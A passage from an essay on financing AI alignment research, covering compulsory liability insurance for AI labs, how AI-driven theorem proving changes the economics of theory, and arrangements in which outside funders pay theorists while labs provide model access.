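The scheme also makes labs give some weight to harm to strangers, which a purely commercial research body might ignore. But the insurer counts damage only up to the policy limit. If each accident would do $100 billion of harm, the research in the example would be worth $400 million a year to society, but the insurer would still value it at $8 million. A large enough catastrophe might also leave nobody to make a claim.

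Trout warns that if courts hold a lab liable only when it falls below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer may avoid research that would raise that standard. Making labs pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, would remove this problem. Insurers also misprice risks they have never considered, as they did before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Trout sees public grants as essential even with compulsory insurance. Insurers can't be expected to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. The proposal would probably help research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems and testing for dangerous abilities, and do almost nothing for agent theory. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI, though the company did not fund the research.)

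### When AI can prove the theorems

AI systems can now prove major theorems, so theory may become much cheaper. A proof that costs $2 million and is worth $1.5 million to one lab needs outside support today. If AI cut the cost to $200,000, that lab would pay for the proof alone, and everyone else would benefit.

Cheaper theory doesn't necessarily close the gap for the field as a whole. In the simplest version of the four-lab example, if costs fell by 90 percent, the labs would buy 100 times as much theory. But the best amount would also be 100 times larger, so the labs would still provide only 1/625 of it. The gap would shrink only if the field ran out of valuable theorems to prove.

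Automation also changes who can produce theory. A lab can publish a proof and keep the model that found it, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. Resolution expects that outsiders will have to wait a long time for some of the most advanced models. Labs may refuse to share them with organizations that have weak security, and in some cases the decision may not be the labs' alone.

This could make outside money much less effective. Suppose the cost of producing theory has fallen by 90 percent, but only for the labs, which now produce 400 units for 40. A foundation that spends 100 at the old price gets 100 units. If the labs respond by producing 100 fewer, the grant saves them 10 and adds no theory. If the foundation's grantees could use the labs' models, the same money would buy 1,000 units, two and a half times what the labs would have produced alone. Labs with their own reasons to employ theorists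 would cut back less, but access to the models would still let each grant buy more theory.

Proving theorems is only part of alignment theory. Resolution says that AI systems don't yet match the best human researchers at deciding which theorems are worth proving. It also expects its own theories to be simplified, so even a computer-checked proof won't settle whether a real system is safe. One of its aims is to prove that, under certain assumptions about the training, a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare when given enough time and data. Someone still has to find out how closely those assumptions hold for real models.

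If AI can produce thousands of correct but irrelevant theorems, funders will find it even harder to identify good work. They may need to spend less on proving results and more on experienced people who can choose questions and test assumptions.

### Outside money with lab access

Under a mixed arrangement, outsiders would pay the theorists, and labs would provide models, computing power and advice from engineers. The theorists could study questions with no commercial value and still learn how labs train their systems. Labs could also lend staff to outside institutes, as nuclear companies lend staff to their joint body.

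A lab that gives outsiders access risks leaks of its most valuable technology, and the outsiders must pay for strong security. If a secure system costs $5 million a year, an institute with a $100 million budget can afford it, but three theorists living on small grants can't. Resolution gives this expense as one reason to build a large organization. It hopes to share its tools for automated research with others, but doesn't know whether security rules will allow sharing them.

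The lab also gains power over the theorists, because it can withdraw access from anyone who criticizes it. Funders could reduce this danger by agreeing with the lab in advance on how long access will last and on the theorists' right to publish unwelcome results. Access to several labs' models would help too. *Crowding-in versus crowding-out of public good research* (2016), a study of partnerships between universities and companies, emphasizes that the effect of private money on public research depends on how the two sides bargain. An institute with secure funding can refuse bad terms more easily than one that needs a lab's money as well as its models.

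Support from one side may also attract support from the other. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* models how this can happen when a charity's quality is hard to judge, because a grant from one funder may persuade others that its work is good. A lab that gives theorists valuable computing time might send a similar signal if it has examined the project and isn't only seeking publicity.

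Some theory can be done without this arrangement. Someone searching for a better definition of an agent may need a salary and good colleagues more than an unreleased model, so a small grant with no lab involved can pay for useful work. Access to unreleased models matters more for theorists who want AI to do much of the proving, or who need to check whether their assumptions fit the latest systems.
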